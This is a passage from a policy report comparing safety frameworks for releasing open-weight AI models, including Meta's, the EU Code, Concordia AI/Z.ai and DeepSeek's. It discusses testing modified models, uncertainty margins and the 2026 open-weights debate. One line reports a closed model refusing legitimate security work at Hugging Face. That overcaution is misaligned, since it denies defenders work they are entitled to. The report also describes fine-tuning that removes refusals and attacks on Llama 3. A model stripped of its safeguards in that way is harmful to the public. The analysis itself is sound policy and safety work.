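METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, Meta would not release a model that gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic outcome, and would stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" such an outcome. The word "uniquely" introduces a marginal comparison, since a model can't uniquely enable something that existing tools already allow. The framework requires testers to consider the tools and software an attacker might add, but does not specifically require them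 to fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Consistent with this, Meta left such a test out of its assessment of Code World Model. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act, which is binding. The Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not the weights are public. According to Özcan and colleagues, the drafters recognised that developers can't easily monitor an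 open model after release, so they emphasised safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

The Code's safety chapter requires testers to try to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. The Code has no separate test for open weights. But anyone can fine-tune an open model, so a developer that tested only the released version would struggle to claim it had matched a realistic attacker.

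A company that substantially modifies someone else's model can become the legally responsible provider. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1%, so a company could remove a model's refusals, or train it on security work, and stay far below the cutoff. Because the law may not require anyone to test the modified version, the original developer's tests before release matter more.

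#### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which is specifically about open weights. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people will use the model;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning the abilities that make a particular harm possible;
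- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the risk from its environment, threat sources and capabilities exceeds what society can absorb. Open release widens the range of environments and attackers, so an open model reaches the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one. For example, a developer that would accept a capability score of 60 for a hosted model might accept only 50 for an open one.

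Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Placing a model in the green zone is justified only if the developer has tested modified versions, and Tse and colleagues call this testing "a necessary step". The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige developers to run these tests.

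It also gives no numbers or weightings for the four dimensions, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Societal resilience is especially hard to apply. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but published model weights become available in every country at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the countries least able to cope.

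#### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published its own policy on December 3, 2026. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company sorts each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tier depends on how the model compares with others:

| Tier | Comparison with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
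|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", stricter safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A documented safety margin below the red lines |

This combines the two tests. In the earlier example, each of the four releases beats the best open model, so each would need an analysis against the red lines, and the fourth should fail. DeepSeek also records each release's marginal and cumulative contribution to risk, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

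Under the policy, DeepSeek can still publish some models above the danger threshold without a red-line analysis. Once somebody has published the model that scores 62, for example, a new model scoring 61 falls into L1. A model's tier also depends on which test DeepSeek uses. GLM-5.3 matched a leading closed model at reproducing known flaws but was well behind at building exploits, so it might belong in L3 by one measure and L2 by the other.

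刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without the safeguards that protect its hosted service. These tests show what someone could do with an unmodified downloaded copy, but not what they could do after fine-tuning it. Neither 刘 nor 程 lists fine-tuning among the required tests. According to Actualno, the red lines are based mainly on expert judgement. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's own teams, and invites outside experts when it considers them necessary.

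| Rules | Main test | Testing of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Absolute, with an exception if rivals release | Advised: fine-tuning when OpenAI will release the weights |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Absolute, with a marginal element | Absent as a specific requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Absolute | Required in general terms: testers must match realistic attackers |
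| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Absolute, adjusted for open weights | Advised as "a necessary step" |
| DeepSeek's policy | Both | Required without hosted safeguards; no reported requirement to fine-tune |

### Uncertainty and an irreversible choice

A developer should compare the threshold with a cautious estimate of the model's ability, which will be higher than the test score. Suppose the modified model scores 55, with a standard error of 2 points, and the threshold is 60. Chance variation in the test puts the upper limit at about 58.3, at 95% confidence. If adversaries could plausibly add another 4 points with methods the testers didn't try, the cautious estimate is 62.3. With both adjustments, the model fails, even though its test score is below the threshold.

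The 4 points for the elicitation gap are much less certain than the 3.3 for chance. More test questions can shrink the error bars, but they don't show whether better training would have raised the score. Under the EU Code, companies must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment. Tse and colleagues add that risk estimates for open models are more uncertain than those for hosted ones, and that developers should report this.

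Release is irreversible, which is a separate reason for caution. A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, so it may be better to wait and learn more even when release looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose release would bring benefits worth 10 units, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause a loss of 100. Releasing now is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average. Now suppose that waiting three months reduces the benefits to 9, but allows a further test that would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would release the model in the 95% of cases where it is safe, so waiting would be worth about 8.6 on average. If the test caught only half of the dangerous cases, waiting would still be worth about 6.3.

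If the developer learned nothing in those three months, waiting would be worth only 4, less than releasing immediately. A delay is therefore useful only if somebody uses it to test the model, fix security flaws or prepare in other ways. A hosted model needs less delay because its developer can switch it off. If the developer could do so after a loss of 10 instead of 100, immediate release would be worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, more than waiting could achieve.

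These numbers are invented, and real developers can't estimate the probabilities this precisely. Some of the benefits lost by delaying a release are also lost permanently, since a hospital that gets a useful model a year late can't recover that year.

### What people lose when a developer withholds weights

Defenders may lose the most, because a closed model might refuse legitimate security work, as happened to Hugging Face when it investigated its break-in.

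Researchers lose access to a model's internals when its developer withholds the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that some work on interpretability (explaining how a model produces its answers) and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) is impossible through an ordinary API. Outsiders can also use open weights to check a developer's claims. Much of the research on tampering, such as Che and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3, depended on open weights.

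The economic benefits are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but note there is little research on open-weight models specifically.

A fair comparison should treat benefits and risks the same way. If a new model adds little risk because similar models are already available, it probably adds little benefit for the same reason. A developer can't consistently weigh the full benefits of open models against only the small risk that one release adds. There are exceptions, such as a model that is no more capable than its rivals but much cheaper to run, though the lower price also helps attackers.

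Instead of releasing the weights openly, a developer can first give access to vetted researchers and security teams, which Tse and colleagues say preserves many of the benefits. This would not help a small, unvetted organisation or a company that can't depend on a foreign supplier. The benefit lost by withholding the weights is therefore the difference between what open release would provide and what the best restricted access the developer would actually offer would provide.

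### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that they accepted that open models have "real and distinct risks". However, they argued that open models help people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

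Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the following month, reports that Anthropic said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. The post calls this position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that expectation was right, Anthropic's position would rule out many future releases, even though the company had not called for a ban.

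Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But their disagreement about defence isn't only commercial, and the answer may differ by field. A defender can use an open model to find a software flaw and fix it within days. Producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, even with a model's help.

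Astral Codex Ten reports that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral on open weights, and it does the same. It expects open weights to become unsustainable. Even so, it argues against putting political effort into a ban before a first serious incident, because governments rarely act against a future threat but react strongly after an attack. It expects hacking to cause large but recoverable losses. It also expects AI to make biological attacks slightly more effective before making them vastly more effective, so a small attack would probably provide a warning.

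The post itself gives the strongest counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there may be no attempt while an attack would still be small. Another problem is that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but the openly released model used in the attack would still be in circulation.

Astral Codex Ten finds it reassuring that most bioterrorist attacks have killed nobody, but The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* argues that would-be attackers failed largely because they lacked technical knowledge. It cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and motivation but not enough expertise. If an AI model can supply that knowledge, past failures are a weaker guide to the future, though less so if attackers also failed for lack of materials, laboratory skill or organisation.

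The Counterfactual proposes four levels of US intervention. The first three would apply only if the government concluded that open models posed an unacceptable risk, for example after standard tests of dangerous capabilities. Worst-case estimates could therefore trigger government action as well as guide a developer's decision. Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish a more capable model only with credible evidence that it had controlled the risks. They warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

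Opponents of restrictions worry more about government power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is that the US government will harm innovation and liberty by favouring closed models. It accepts valid concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but treats these as reasons for specific measures. By contrast, *Red Lines* (2026), a US report on national security, calls advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat and counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight models.

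### Government action up to December 2026

The US debate over open-weight models was still unresolved in early December. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to the models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). According to Astral Codex Ten, some officials in the Trump administration were suspicious of open weights because of competition with China, but had not asked for a full ban as of August.

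A US ban would have limited reach because the strongest open models come from China and people can copy them anywhere. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. Ding and Anderson quote an analyst who sees strategic motives in the export proposal, because Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as valuable assets. A ban with that purpose might keep dangerous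 weights from foreign attackers while leaving them available inside China.

The proposal was still a draft, and it is unclear how it would apply to weights on a public website, which anyone abroad can download. If the final rules cover such releases, developers elsewhere will find it harder to justify publishing a dangerous model by arguing that a Chinese competitor would soon do the same.

Attackers were already using open models by then. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The attacks did not lead to the immediate ban that Astral Codex Ten expects after a serious incident, but they may have been too small to test that prediction.
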